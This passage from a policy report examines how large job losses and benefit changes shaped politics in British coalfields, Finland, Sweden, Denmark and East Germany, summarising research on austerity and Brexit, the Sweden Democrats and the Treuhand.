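Many former miners never appeared in the unemployment figures because they claimed a benefit for people of working age who were too ill to work. This benefit has had several names but is best known as *incapacity benefit*. It usually paid more than unemployment benefit, and claimants did not have to look for a job. After decades underground, many miners had damaged lungs or backs and could easily qualify.

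Official unemployment in pit villages was between 10 and 15 per cent, Times Higher Education reported in 1995. Christina Beatty and Stephen Fothergill of Sheffield Hallam University estimated that real unemployment among men might be 30 per cent, counting people on government training schemes, early retirees and those registered as permanently sick. They called the difference *hidden unemployment*.

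Researchers have since refined the method. They estimate how many people in a place would claim incapacity benefits at full employment, allowing for worse local health, and treat claims above that number as hidden unemployment. *The persistence of hidden unemployment among incapacity claimants* argues that the claims are legitimate. A man with a bad back may well find a desk job in a town where employers are short of staff, but have no chance in a village where the only vacancies are for heavy work.

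By 2004, 336,000 working-age adults in the English and Welsh coalfields were claiming incapacity benefits, compared with 67,000 claiming unemployment benefits, according to a report quoted in *Mining communities, unemployment and incapacity benefits*. The report put the number of hidden unemployed men at up to 100,000.

The estimate depends heavily on how much allowance one makes for the poorer health of coalfield residents. In 2021, 7.1 per cent of residents of the English and Welsh coalfields reported bad or very bad health, compared with 5.2 per cent across England and Wales. But mining alone can no longer explain the claims. Fothergill and colleagues note that nearly all former miners have reached pension age, yet almost 600,000 people in the coalfields, one in six of those aged 16 to 64, still claim out-of-work benefits of some kind. The coalfields have 57 employee jobs for every 100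 residents of working age, compared with 75 in Great Britain as a whole.

Warehouses now employ about 176,000 people there, nearly as many as coal did just before the strike. Many of the new jobs went to migrants from abroad, partly because older residents with health problems avoided such physical work. As in the American factory towns, most of the new jobs did not go to the people who had lost the old ones.

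Incapacity benefit was thus a form of early exit from work, as disability insurance was in the United States, and neither was planned as a policy for displaced workers. It gave households a modest and fairly secure income. For about 25 years after the strike, most of these places kept electing Labour members of parliament, and radical parties had little success. The benefits do not fully explain this, because loyalty to Labour had many other sources.

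### Benefit cuts and the rise of UKIP

In 2010 a Conservative-led coalition took office and began to cut public spending after the financial crisis. By 2015 welfare spending per person had fallen by 23 per cent after inflation in the average local district, and the poorest districts lost most. Over the same years the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which wanted to take Britain out of the European Union, grew from a fringe group into the third-largest party by votes. In June 2016, 51.9 per cent of voters chose to leave.

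Fetzer (2019), in *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?*, tested whether the cuts contributed to this. He used Beatty and Fothergill's estimates, compiled from official data, of how much each district stood to lose from welfare reform. The losses averaged £447 a year per working-age adult, ranging from £177 in the City of London to £914 in Blackpool, a seaside resort. Fetzer compared how UKIP's vote changed after 2010 in districts that lost more and those that lost less. UKIP's vote in local elections had not been diverging between these districts before the cuts began.

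To get from UKIP's vote to the referendum, he used the statistical link between the party's gains in a district and the district's Leave vote. He did the calculation in three ways:

| Elections used | UKIP gain due to cuts (points) | Leave vote per point of UKIP gain | Leave vote due to cuts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| European elections | 3.5 | 1.9 | 6.7 |
| Local elections, average after 2010 | 6.5 | 0.9 | 5.9 |
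| Local elections, by 2015 | 11.9 | 0.9 | 10.7 |

Leave won by 3.8 points, so on any of these figures Remain would have won without the cuts.

Fetzer also followed individuals, using a survey that covers the same roughly 40,000 households each year. He looked at people affected when the government abolished a rebate on local tax for poorer households, cut help with rent for social tenants who had a spare bedroom (the "bedroom tax"), and replaced a disability benefit with one that required regular reassessment. After the changes, people in these groups became 2.6 to 5.1 percentage points more likely to support UKIP, in a sample where average support was 4.7 per cent. They also became more likely to think that public officials did not care about them.

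People with a lifetime award of the old disability benefit became significantly more likely to believe that officials did not care, even though they should, in principle, have received a similar amount under the new benefit. They had to go through assessments that many found humiliating.

*Brexit wasn't caused by austerity, and here's the proof*, a critique by two doctoral students in The Independent, pointed out that the cuts Fetzer followed in the survey affected only about 10 per cent of people. Those people were about 7 points more likely to favour leaving, which adds only 0.7 points to the national Leave vote, less than the 1.9-point swing needed to reverse the result. The claim that austerity decided the referendum therefore depends on the comparison of districts, which also captures other cuts and their effects on the local economy. Fetzer estimates that each pound of lost benefits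 reduced local output by about £2.40, so shop workers who had never claimed benefits could also have suffered.

The critics also thought that UKIP had simply become better at reaching voters who already agreed with it. Fetzer found no sign that the party had started fielding candidates especially in the districts with the deepest cuts, but he acknowledges that his data are imperfect. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019), found his arguments fairly convincing but suggested that the poorest places may have been moving to the far right anyway and that the cuts happened to fall there. Steady trends before 2010 make this less likely but do not rule it out, since the recession and the euro crisis struck at about the same time.

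Some objections concern who voted to leave. The political scientist Robert Ford showed that UKIP did best among voters who thought the cuts had not gone far enough. Fetzer answered in *Debunking myths on links between austerity and Brexit* (2019) that this group was tiny, and that about half of UKIP's voters thought the cuts had gone too far. Pensioners, whose benefits the government largely protected, voted heavily to leave, but Fetzer argues that many of them had always disliked the European Union. He attributes about 35 of Leave's 52 percentage points to lifelong opponents of the EU and between 6 and 11 to austerity.

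The evidence on individuals is good enough to show that cuts pushed the people affected towards UKIP and away from the Conservatives. The referendum figure is much less certain. It is the product of two estimates, and the places where UKIP gained may also have had other reasons to vote Leave. It also compares what happened with a Britain that made no cuts, although all three main parties had accepted in 2010 that some were necessary.

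### Chinese imports and the Brexit vote

*Global Competition and Brexit* (Colantone and Stanig, 2016), a British counterpart to the American research on China, compared each region's exposure to Chinese imports between 1990 and 2007 with its referendum result. It used Chinese exports to the United States as an instrument for this exposure. A region one standard deviation more exposed than another, roughly the typical gap between regions, voted about 2 percentage points more for Leave.

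Service workers in exposed regions responded as strongly as factory workers, though retired people did not. Colantone and Stanig conclude that people were reacting to their area's decline and not only to their own losses, and blame the outcome on globalisation without effective compensation.

Many Leave voters would have given immigration as their reason instead. The foreign-born share of the workforce had grown from about 7 to 18 per cent since 1997, and one critic doubted that such a large change could have had no political effect. In the 2016 version of their paper, Colantone and Stanig found that regions with more immigrants did not vote more for Leave. The published version (2018) reports one exception, for immigrants from Eastern European countries that had recently joined the EU. Hostility to immigration strongly predicted a Leave vote, and once they controlled for it, Chinese imports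 explained very little more of the vote. But that hostility was greater where imports had done more damage. They suggest that immigration became a scapegoat for economic decline, although their data cannot establish how that happened in people's minds.

The import surge cannot explain when UKIP took off, since it was largely over years earlier. Fetzer shows that the number of benefit claimants in the regions most exposed to Chinese imports grew steadily until 2010, after which the government cut their benefits. He also shows that earnings fell among people without qualifications, and by much the same amount for those who had never worked in manufacturing, mining or farming, so trade was only one of the reasons they had come to rely on benefits.

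### Taking compensation away

Places with many routine jobs had lost much of their industry decades earlier, but before 2010 UKIP did no better there than elsewhere. For people without qualifications, growing benefits had made up for part of the fall in earnings since about 2005. Benefits stopped growing in 2011, and UKIP's support in these areas rose soon afterwards. The British evidence suggests that compensation can postpone a political reaction for a long time without removing its cause. It does not establish that paying compensation and then withdrawing it is worse than never paying it, since voters in American factory towns also turned to more radical politicians.

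A benefit cut is also easier to blame on someone than the decline of a coalfield, which takes decades and happens partly because of cheaper foreign coal and the switch to gas. A cut has a date and a minister responsible for it. Yet UKIP had not campaigned especially hard against austerity. The Leave campaign told voters that immigration was closing their hospitals and that money sent to Brussels could go to the health service instead. Voters who had lost income through a decision made in London could therefore end up angry at the European Union.

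Politics in these places remained unsettled after the vote to leave the EU. Mansfield, a former mining town in Nottinghamshire, voted 71 per cent for Leave in 2016. In 2019 the Conservatives won old Labour coalfield seats such as Bolsover and Leigh, and in 2024 Labour won both back. In May 2025 Reform UK, led by UKIP's former leader Nigel Farage, took control of the councils in Durham, Doncaster, Nottinghamshire, Derbyshire and Staffordshire, all of which include former coalfields. It also won Lincolnshire, which had no coal mines, so the old industrial areas were part of a wider revolt. That October Labour lost a Welsh parliament by-election in Caerphilly, in the South Wales coalfield, coming third behind the Welsh nationalists and Reform. This party upheaval has lasted more than a decade, but the rules of politics have held throughout.

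About 350,000 working-age people in the coalfields were claiming disability benefits in 2023. When the Labour government proposed in 2025 to make those benefits harder to get, more than a hundred Labour MPs threatened to vote against the plan, and ministers dropped that part of it.

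## Finland, Sweden and Denmark: large job losses in generous welfare states

Britain supported its former miners with a sickness benefit not designed for them. The Nordic countries had welfare systems designed to protect anyone who lost a job, and in the early 1990s Finland and Sweden had to support huge numbers of unemployed people. Finland lost 433,000 jobs between 1990 and 1993, about one in six, which is well above this report's threshold for a large shock. Unemployment rose from 3.5 per cent to a peak of 18.9 per cent.

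Finland and Sweden had deregulated banks and capital markets in the 1980s, and households and firms had borrowed heavily against rising property prices. When the world economy turned down, the high interest rates used to defend the fixed exchange rates ruined many borrowers. Finland also lost much of its eastern trade after the Soviet Union cancelled their trade agreement in December 1990.

In *Two of a kind*, Kautto (2000) compared the two crises for a Swedish government commission. By his figures, they affected workers similarly, even though Finland's economy shrank more than twice as much.

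| | Finland | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in GDP, 1990–93 | 11% | 5% |
| Jobs lost, 1990–93 | 433,000 | 538,000 |
| Fall in employment, 1990–98 | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Public-sector jobs lost, 1990–98 | 80,000 | 344,000 |
| People on social assistance in 1996, the peak year | 610,000 (11.9% of the population) | 753,000 (8.5%) |

In Finland every industry lost jobs at once, and construction lost about half of its jobs. In Sweden exporters cut jobs first, then builders and shops as people spent less, and finally the state and the municipalities as the government tried to balance its budget. Sweden's unemployment rate stayed well below Finland's, partly because Sweden put more people into training and subsidised jobs early on.

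### Almost everyone got poorer

The *Gini coefficient*, the usual measure of inequality, is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. Between 1991 and 1993 the coefficient for income from work and capital rose in both countries, as one would expect when so many people stop earning. The coefficient for disposable income, after taxes and benefits, hardly changed. In Finland, cash benefits grew from 13 to 23 per cent of GDP, partly because GDP had fallen.

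Aaberge, Björklund and colleagues, in *Unemployment Shocks and Income Distribution*, found only limited support for the idea that unemployment benefits kept income inequality from rising in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. Part of the explanation is that people with jobs were losing income too. Between 1991 and 1992 disposable income fell in every Finnish occupational group except pensioners. If most groups lose income at the same time, the distribution changes little, even if many of the unemployed are in serious trouble.

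The number of Finns on social assistance, the means-tested help of last resort, nearly doubled between 1990 and 1996. The long-term unemployed were still worse off in 1997 than in 1992, and the incomes of young people living alone went from 14 per cent above those of single pensioners to 11 per cent below. Inequality began to rise after 1993, once the economy was growing again. In Finland this was mainly because the richest tenth received much more income from capital.

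### Governments changed and kept cutting

The Centre Party led Finland's government from 1991 and began cutting spending in its first year. It lowered earnings-related unemployment benefits by 3 per cent in 1992, then tightened the rules for getting them. From 1994, young people who had never worked received a separate payment instead of the basic unemployment allowance, equal in size but with stricter conditions. The Social Democrats attacked the government over unemployment and won the 1995 election. They formed a coalition that stretched from the conservatives to the former communists, kept all the existing cuts and added more. Kautto reports a Finnish ministry's calculation that social spending in 1996 was 8.6 per cent lower than it would have been without the savings.

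Sweden went through much the same sequence. A conservative-led government lost office in 1994, and the Social Democrats who replaced it made most of the cuts. The replacement rate for unemployment and sickness benefits fell from 90 to 80 and then 75 per cent, before returning to 80 per cent in 1998. About half of Sweden's deficit reduction came from higher taxes, while Finland relied much more on spending cuts.

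Voters punished the governments in office but didn't turn to radical parties. The populist Finnish Rural Party won only one seat in 1995. New Democracy, a populist party that had entered the Swedish parliament in 1991, lost all its seats in 1994. Neither Finland nor Sweden had serious unrest. Finland lost a sixth of its jobs but had no party upheaval by the standards used here.

### How Danish flexicurity works

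Unemployment in Denmark was also high in the early 1990s, but it fell by about half over the rest of the decade. Many economists attributed the fall to a combination of policies known as *flexicurity*. Employers can dismiss workers easily, the state replaces much of the lost pay, and job centres push people towards new work.

Danish employers can dismiss workers without official permission, often with only a few weeks' notice for manual workers and with little or no severance pay. A worker who belongs to an unemployment insurance fund, as most do, can then claim 90 per cent of her former pay for up to two years. The payment is capped, so a cleaner may receive close to the full 90 per cent while an engineer receives less than half of his salary. Both must apply for jobs and accept training or a subsidised post if the job centre offers one. Because firms can dismiss people cheaply, they risk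 less when they hire, which should mean more vacancies for people who lose their jobs.

The employer pays only for the first day or two of unemployment. Members of unemployment insurance funds pay a monthly fee, and taxpayers cover most of the rest, including the job centres and courses. Fees do not rise much in a recession, so taxpayers bear most of the extra cost. In many other countries, firms bear more of the cost through severance pay, or workers bear it themselves.

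The Danish system depends on other employers hiring. When many firms cut jobs at once, retraining does not lead to work and people use up their two years of unemployment benefit. In 2010 parliament halved the maximum benefit period from four years to two, just as the financial crisis had made jobs scarce. Tens of thousands of people ran out of benefit when the new limit took full effect in 2013.

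### What Chinese imports did to Danish and Finnish workers

Denmark and Finland faced the same surge of Chinese imports as the American factory towns. Utar (2018), in *Workers beneath the Floodgates*, measured its effects on Danish workers. When China joined the World Trade Organization, Europe began to remove its quotas on Chinese textiles and clothing. Utar compared workers at firms that made goods the quotas had protected with workers in the same industry and occupation at firms that did not, and followed both groups for about ten years.

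Workers at the exposed firms had lower earnings, less employment and less stable jobs over the whole decade. Utar gives a mixed answer on whether Denmark deals with such shocks better than the United States, because Danes found work in growing industries, which few displaced American factory workers managed, but still lost earnings in the long run. The 2014 version of *Workers beneath the Floodgates* found that the workers who adjusted worst were older, less educated or trained in skills useful only in their old industry.

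*International Trade and Job Polarization* (Keller and Utar, 2023) found that import competition reduced the number of Danes in mid-wage occupations and moved people into both better-paid and worse-paid ones. Better-educated workers were more likely to move into the better-paid ones.

Finnish records show a similar divide. In *Worker-Level Consequences of Import Shocks*, Nilsson Hakkala and Huttunen separated competition from finished Chinese goods from Finnish firms' use of Chinese parts. As an instrument, they used China's share of world exports to other EU countries, much as Autor and colleagues used its exports to other rich countries. Both kinds of import made all workers more likely to lose their jobs, especially production workers, and competition from finished goods did more harm. Production workers also lost the most earnings, while the wages of highly skilled workers rose.

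*Chinese imports to turn Finland's labour market upside down*, a press release from VATT, the Finnish research institute that published the study, quotes Nilsson Hakkala advising firms to see the imports as an opportunity. Firms could, on this view, move unprofitable production to China and stay competitive in the rest. That may be good advice for the firms, but the study found that the adjustment hurt their production workers.

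After the shock of the 1990s, Finns who had worked for exporters to the Soviet Union also earned less for years, and the loss was larger where many of their neighbours had depended on the same trade. The Nordic systems therefore did not prevent long-term losses, although researchers comparing laid-off workers across Europe have found smaller losses in Scandinavia than in southern Europe.

### The rise of the Sweden Democrats

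The Sweden Democrats are a nationalist party, founded in 1988, that campaigns mainly against immigration. They won 2.9 per cent of the vote in 2006, entered parliament with 5.7 per cent in 2010, and became the third-largest party with 12.9 per cent in 2014. In 2022 they won 20.5 per cent.

*Economic Losers and Political Winners* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2019) linked the rise of the Sweden Democrats to two events. The first was a set of reforms by the centre-right coalition that took office in 2006 promising to "make work pay". The coalition cut taxes on earnings in five steps, which gave a person on the median income about 10 per cent more to spend. It also reduced unemployment, sickness and disability benefits, or let them fall behind wages, and made them harder to get. The second event was the financial crisis, when Swedish GDP fell by 5 per cent in a single year.

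The economists used records of the whole adult population to identify who had lost from each event. They called people without steady, adequately paid work *outsiders*, a group that included the unemployed, people on long-term sick leave or disability benefits, and poor pensioners. By 2012, outsiders' disposable incomes had fallen about 20 per cent further behind those of people with steady jobs, the *insiders*, than in 2005. Much of that gap opened because insiders' incomes grew while outsiders' stagnated.

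The financial crisis mainly threatened a different group, people with steady jobs that consisted largely of routine tasks. Among those who had held steady jobs in 2006, the share of routine workers drawing unemployment benefit peaked at more than 8 per cent and stayed above 7 per cent until 2012. The share among other workers remained at about 4 per cent.

Outsiders and routine workers made up about half of the adult population but roughly 60 per cent of the Sweden Democrats' local councillors. They made up about 35 per cent of councillors in the other parties, including those on the left. Among the Sweden Democrats' councillors, the unemployed and people on disability benefits were the most over-represented. This helps explain why people who had lost income didn't simply vote for the left, which promised more generous benefits. Left-wing politicians mostly had secure jobs, and surveys suggested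 that the economic shocks had weakened trust in government, which the established left-wing parties had long been part of.

Voters followed a similar pattern. In surveys from 2011 to 2014, 14 per cent of outsiders supported the Sweden Democrats, compared with 8 per cent of insiders. Among insiders, routine workers were about twice as likely as the rest to support the party. The party also gained most in municipalities where outsiders' incomes had fallen furthest behind those of insiders. In a rough calculation, Dal Bó and colleagues attributed 4.7 percentage points of the party's gain between 2002 and 2014 to this growing gap.

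The share of immigrants in a municipality did not predict support for the party once the economists accounted for these losses. Of the many other immigration measures they tried, only the immigrant share in the wider commuting area made any difference. But hostility to immigration clearly mattered, since the party's voters shared it. Dal Bó and colleagues think the economic losses led people who were already hostile to immigration to change how they voted. Outsiders who opposed immigration left the centre-right parties that had cut their benefits, while routine workers came mainly from the left.

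This is close to what Fetzer found in Britain, but it rests on correlations, and the economists say they have not fully established the causes. The later, published version, *Economic and Social Outsiders but Political Insiders*, shifts the emphasis to the party's base, which it describes as marginalised people with weak ties to both the labour market and traditional families. Its abstract doesn't mention the reforms. The evidence that the party represents people on the margins of working life is therefore stronger than the evidence that the benefit cuts caused its rise.

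Sirus Dehdari's *Economic Distress and Support for Radical Right Parties* gives more direct evidence about job losses. He found that each layoff notice to a low-skilled worker born in Sweden added between 0.17 and 0.45 votes for the Sweden Democrats. The effect was larger where many low-skilled immigrants lived, which suggests that local immigration mattered more than Dal Bó and colleagues found. But in *Understanding the role of immigration and economic factors* (2025), Dehdari calls the research on immigration levels and far-right voting inconclusive. The 2015 refugee crisis cannot have started the Sweden Democrats' rise, because they were already the third-largest party in 2014.

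### The Finns Party, and where things stand in 2026

Finland's radical right grew more suddenly than Sweden's. The Finns Party, which replaced the Rural Party in 1995, won 4 per cent of the vote in 2007 and 19 per cent in 2011. It is doubtful that this was a reaction to spending cuts in a country with very little immigration, as HuffPost presents it, because the heaviest cuts had come about fifteen years earlier and the party's 2011 campaign was largely about bailouts for other euro countries. In Denmark, the anti-immigration Danish People's Party won 21 per cent in 2015, so flexicurity did not prevent party upheaval either.

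In the 2023 parliamentary election the Finns Party won 20 per cent of the vote and joined a right-wing coalition, with its leader as finance minister. That government cut benefits for the unemployed, and trade unions responded with several weeks of strikes in early 2024. Since September 2024 an unemployed Finn's earnings-related benefit has dropped to 80 per cent of its starting level after about two months and to 75 per cent after about eight. The party won less than 8 per cent in the 2025 local elections, and the next parliamentary election is in April 2027. A radical party that gains power can lose voters quickly, and it may not protect the benefits its voters use.

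Since October 2025, Sweden's unemployment insurance has paid 80 per cent of former earnings, up to a ceiling, with the rate falling in steps to 65 per cent. In the September 2026 election, the Sweden Democrats lost votes for the first time since they entered parliament. With 94 per cent of districts counted, IEP's *Wahlmonitor* (2026), a German election briefing, put them at 17.6 per cent, behind the conservative Moderates. The centre-left opposition won narrowly, with a projected 176 seats to 173. McElroy (2026), in *Sweden's left bloc wins power after divisive election*, reported that the Social Democrat Magdalena Andersson would return as prime minister. But on the same day Rittelmeyer (2026), in *Die schwedische AfD hat sich nicht entzaubert*, thought the Sweden Democrats might still get ministers in a new government.

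### Generosity, trust or exports?

Sweden lost far more jobs in the 1990s than in the financial crisis, yet the radical right grew after the smaller shock. Benefit levels alone cannot explain this, because governments cut benefits in both periods. The losses were distributed differently, however. In the 1990s people with jobs also became poorer, and governments raised taxes. After 2006 the government cut taxes for people with jobs and squeezed the incomes of people without them. This suggests that voters may tolerate a large loss if most people share it, and resent a smaller one if others are visibly gaining. Finland is a partial exception, because inequality there grew from 1994 but the radical right made no breakthrough for another seventeen years.

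Generous benefits still kept most people who lost their jobs solvent, and the Nordic countries absorbed the losses in the sense used in this report. In the 1990s, Swedish unemployment benefits never fell below 75 per cent of previous earnings for people with a work record, although a cap on payments lowered the share for the better paid. In the American towns that lost factories to Chinese competition, public payments replaced between a tenth and a fifth of the lost income.

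Finnish governments, unions and employers kept negotiating wages together throughout the depression, which Katzenstein's account of small states suggests is another reason for the calm. The 1995 coalition also included so many parties that voters could hardly blame one side for the cuts. But such agreement can leave angry voters without a mainstream alternative. Lindvall and Rueda, who studied Swedish elections in the 1990s and 2000s, argue that outsiders who feel ignored by the Social Democrats either withdraw from politics or turn to more radical parties.

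Sweden's radical right was unusually weak in the 1990s. According to the sociologist Jens Rydgren, as summarised in ECPS's *The Sweden Democrats*, this was because class still shaped how people voted, immigration was not yet a major issue, the main parties still offered clear alternatives, and the Sweden Democrats seemed too extreme. None of these reasons had much to do with benefits. Finland, Sweden and Denmark were all small countries when their radical parties grew, so being small offers little protection by itself. Trust may offer more, but Dal Bó and colleagues found that economic losses erode it.

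Exports recovered too late to explain why politics stayed calm in the worst years. Finland and Sweden gave up their fixed exchange rates in the autumn of 1992, their currencies fell, and by 1994 exports were above their pre-crisis level. Employment recovered much more slowly and in 1998 was still 11 per cent below its 1990 level in both countries. The export boom let both governments balance their budgets within about five years without dismantling the welfare state. Finland lost the option of devaluing when it adopted the euro in 1999. After the 2008 financial crisis, its economy took most of a decade to return to its earlier size.

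## East Germany after 1990: a mass shock with very large transfers

East Germany lost about one in three jobs in the early 1990s, compared with one in six in Finland. This is the closest precedent for mass job displacement in a rich state. The communist German Democratic Republic (GDR) had given nearly every adult a job. In October 1990 its 16 million people joined the Federal Republic, a wealthy country of more than 60 million, which became responsible for their incomes. By the end of 1994, East Germany had lost 2.5 to 3 million jobs from a workforce of 8.5 million, according to *Trust we lost* (Kellermann 2022).

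### One currency, two levels of productivity

On 1 July 1990, three months before political union, the West German mark became the currency of both states. Wages converted at one to one, although the rate had until then been four East German marks to one West German mark. An East German who earned 1,200 marks a month had therefore cost her employer the equivalent of 300 West German marks. From July she cost it 1,200, and its customers could now buy western goods instead. Most East German firms immediately became unprofitable. Economists had warned that this would happen, but the federal government wanted a visible sign of unity and hoped to persuade East Germans to stay, since almost 400,000 people a year were moving west in 1989 and 1990.

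Wages then rose further. In 1991 unions and employers in the metal industry agreed to raise eastern pay to the western level by 1994, when East German workers were producing perhaps a third as much as West German ones. West German organisations did most of the bargaining for both sides, and neither side had much to gain from low-wage competition in the east. The Soviet Union and its allies, which had bought much of the GDR's exports, could also no longer pay for them.

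### The Treuhand

The GDR's parliament had set up the Treuhandanstalt, or *Treuhand* ("trust"), an agency to hold the state's firms. From July 1990 it worked under the West German finance ministry, with orders to sell them. It started with about 8,500 companies and 4.1 million employees, and split up the larger companies, which raised the number to some 12,000. Hager, Hennicke and colleagues (2022) calculate in *Privatizations Spark Socialist Backlash* that the Treuhand sold 57 per cent of the firms and closed 28 per cent. The remaining 15 per cent went back to former owners, from whom the Nazis or the GDR had taken them.

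Buyers from West Germany got 51 per cent of the companies, including most of the largest and most productive. Some paid a symbolic one mark. About 3,000 firms, mostly small, went to their own East German managers, who rarely had the credit or western business experience to bid for larger ones.

When the Treuhand closed at the end of 1994, about 1.5 million of its original 4 million jobs remained. Nobody knows how many more disappeared after the sales. The losses were concentrated in industry and farming, so many towns lost their only large employer.

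### What the West paid for

Unemployment in East Germany rose from almost nothing in 1989 to 15.7 per cent in 1994, only about half the rate one would expect if everyone who lost a job had registered as unemployed. This was largely because of West German labour market policy, which the government extended to the East almost in full.

The first response was short-time work, which Germany normally uses to get firms through a temporary fall in orders. In East Germany, special rules let firms claim it for jobs that were never coming back. Nearly two million people were on short-time work in the spring of 1991, many of them working no hours. This delayed layoffs, and as it ended, employment offices moved people into other programmes. In an average month of 1992, about 1.2 million East Germans were registered as unemployed. Roughly 800,000 more had taken early retirement, which by then was open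 to workers from the age of 55. Nearly 500,000 more were in full-time training, and almost 400,000 had jobs in publicly funded job creation schemes, often clearing up the sites of their former factories.

Older workers gained the most from the transfers. Germany's conservative welfare regime could have left East Germans with nothing, because they had never paid into the western system, but the government counted their years of work in the GDR as if they had. It applied the western pension formula to the East from 1992, and because most East German women had worked all their lives, they soon had higher average pensions than women in the West. Unemployment benefit replaced a little over 60 per cent of former take-home pay, and somewhat more for parents.

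Net public transfers from West to East came to about 4 to 5 per cent of West German GDP a year in the 1990s. They equalled about half of East German GDP in 1991 and still around a third in the middle of the decade. Roughly half the money went on pensions, unemployment benefits and other social spending. West Germans paid for the transfers through an income tax surcharge, higher social insurance contributions and public debt. Average household incomes in the East rose towards western levels while jobs were disappearing, which did not happen in the American or British towns that lost their factories.

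Few governments could copy this. East Germany acquired a functioning tax system, courts and social insurance within months, along with thousands of western officials to run them. It also had a partner four times its size with an intact economy. A country that loses a third of its jobs has no comparable partner to pay for its transfers.

### Why so few displaced workers moved

East Germans could legally move to a richer region with the same language and laws, and for a time many did. But most of those who left early went before the worst of the job losses. Emmler and Fitzenberger (2020), in *The role of unemployment and job change*, report that fewer than 200,000 people a year moved west between 1992 and 1999, and that in the mid and late 1990s nearly as many moved east.

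*Workplace Connections and Labor Migration* (Hansch, Nimczik and Spitz-Oener, 2025) uses records of almost everyone who had a job in the GDR in 1989 to follow workers whose workplaces closed. Only 3.6 per cent of these workers switched to a West German employer in the following years. Those who did earned about 12 per cent more after allowing for higher western prices, and their jobs were more secure. Emmler and Fitzenberger find a 20 per cent gain in daily earnings compared with similar people who changed jobs within the East.

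Lack of information is part of the explanation. In interviews shortly after reunification, East Germans overestimated how hard it would be to find work in the West. Hansch and colleagues tested this by comparing people who lost their jobs in the same closure, some of whom had a former colleague already working in the West. GDR planners had assigned people to workplaces, so who had such a colleague was largely a matter of chance. Those who did were about 6 per cent more likely to move, and the effect came almost entirely from colleagues in exactly the same occupation, who could tell them what the work was like. But so few people moved at all that a 6 per cent increase added very few. Emmler and Fitzenberger also found that people who moved were less often married, had fewer children and felt less attached to their home towns, and better information would not change those differences. Generous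 early retirement must have kept some older workers in place too, although neither study measures that.

### Protests, and why they stayed limited

The Treuhand was unpopular, although reunification itself was popular. Hager and colleagues cite a count of 1,032 protests in East Germany between 1990 and 1993, most of them against the Treuhand's decisions. In Eisenach, car workers blocked motorways when the Treuhand decided to close their plant, which employed 4,500 people. In March 1991 about 60,000 people demonstrated against the job losses. On 1 April someone shot and killed the Treuhand's president, Detlev Rohwedder, at his house near Düsseldorf. The Red Army Fraction, a West German left-wing terrorist group, claimed responsibility, but the police have never solved the case.

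The best-known protest took place in 1993 at a potash mine in Bischofferode, a village in Thuringia. The Treuhand had decided to merge the mine with a West German competitor that planned to close it. The miners believed that the mine was profitable and that the new owner wanted to eliminate a rival. They occupied the mine and held an 81-day hunger strike that drew reporters from around the world, but it still closed.

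This unrest was small for a region that had lost a third of its jobs, and it never threatened the constitutional order. Nobody has tested why, so these reasons are inferred from the sequence of events. Money probably mattered most. The unemployed kept an income, whereas in the years before 1933 German governments cut benefits while the Nazi vote grew. Many people also lost their jobs in stages, moving from short-time work to a training course to early retirement, so whole towns seldom lost their jobs all at once. Anyone determined to leave could also move to western Germany.

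The protests also got results, which fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of concessions. In March 1991, as demonstrations spread, the federal government announced a recovery programme for the East worth 24 billion marks over two years. The theory explains the decades of large transfers less well, because East Germans were only a fifth of the population and could neither outvote West Germans nor overthrow the government in Bonn. National solidarity and the wish to stop more people from moving west explain those transfers better than fear of revolt does.

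Unhappy voters could also vote for the Party of Democratic Socialism (PDS), the GDR's former ruling party, which had changed its name and stayed legal. Its share of the eastern vote rose from about 11 per cent in the 1990 federal election to nearly 20 per cent in 1994.

### What losing a job did to trust

Kellermann used the German Socio-Economic Panel, an annual survey of the same people, to test whether the Treuhand years had lasting political effects. She compared East Germans who reported losing a job through a layoff or closure between July 1990 and December 1994 with other East Germans of the same age, sex, education, income and current employment status. The survey had no question about whether the Treuhand was responsible, so she attributed all of these losses to the transition.

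Those who had lost a job were 7 percentage points less likely to agree that people can generally be trusted. They were also less interested in politics, and more likely either to prefer a radical party or to have no party at all. As a check, Kellermann repeated the analysis for East Germans who lost jobs ten years later, when the Treuhand no longer existed. The differences from other East Germans, in percentage points, were:

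| | Lost a job 1990–94 | Lost a job 2000–04 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts people in general | −7.0 | +2.1 |
| Interested in politics | −3.2 | −3.4 |
| Prefers a radical party | +2.4 | −0.3 |
| Prefers no party | +3.3 | +4.3 |

Kellermann concludes that the later job losses had no similar effect, because none of the estimates in the second column is statistically significant. But the estimates for political interest and for having no party are as large as those for the earlier job losses, only less precise. Losing a job at any time in East Germany may well have put people off politics. The loss of trust and the turn to radical parties do look specific to the early 1990s. Job losses among West Germans in the same years had no such effects, which supports her view that it mattered who was to blame.

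Her other results fit an explanation based on blame and lost status better than one based on poverty. The effects were stronger in higher-income households, which had more to lose, and among people who in June 1990 had said they were satisfied with social security in the GDR. They were also mostly stronger among people who stayed in the East.

The claim that these effects have lasted up to thirty years needs qualifying, because the gap in trust is clear in 2003 and 2008 but not in the two later surveys. The gaps in political interest and party attachment, by contrast, were widest after 2000, when many East Germans had given up hope of catching up with the West. The survey has almost no data on East Germans from before 1990, so it cannot rule out that the people who lost their jobs had been less trusting to begin with.

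### Who got the factories

Hager and colleagues studied towns instead of individuals, and looked at who ended up owning the firms. They used a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares changes in places that went through an event with changes in places that did not. Their sample was 1,438 municipalities in which the Treuhand owned at least one firm. If the PDS gained more between 1990 and 1994 where the Treuhand had sold firms than where it had returned them to former owners, the sales are a likely cause.

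In a town where the Treuhand sold every firm, the PDS vote rose by about 1.5 percentage points more than in a town where it returned every firm. Closures had almost the same effect. Both effects were small compared with the party's total gain of about nine points, and both had disappeared by the 1998 election. Hager and colleagues suggest that voters stopped thinking about the Treuhand after it shut down in front of television cameras in December 1994. Officials deliberately gave its successor a dull name, the Federal Agency for Special Unification Related Tasks.

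More surprisingly, job losses do not seem to explain the result. The PDS gained about as much from sales in towns where Treuhand firms had cut a large share of their jobs as in towns where they had cut a smaller share, and people who became unemployed for the first time were no more likely to say they would vote for it. The effect was also no larger around Halle, where the Treuhand's local office was notoriously corrupt, but it disappeared where East German managers had bought the firms. Hager and colleagues conclude that voters objected to the unfairness of handing the economy to West Germans. This is plausible, since 63 per cent of East Germans agreed in 1994 surveys that the West had conquered the GDR in a "colonial style".

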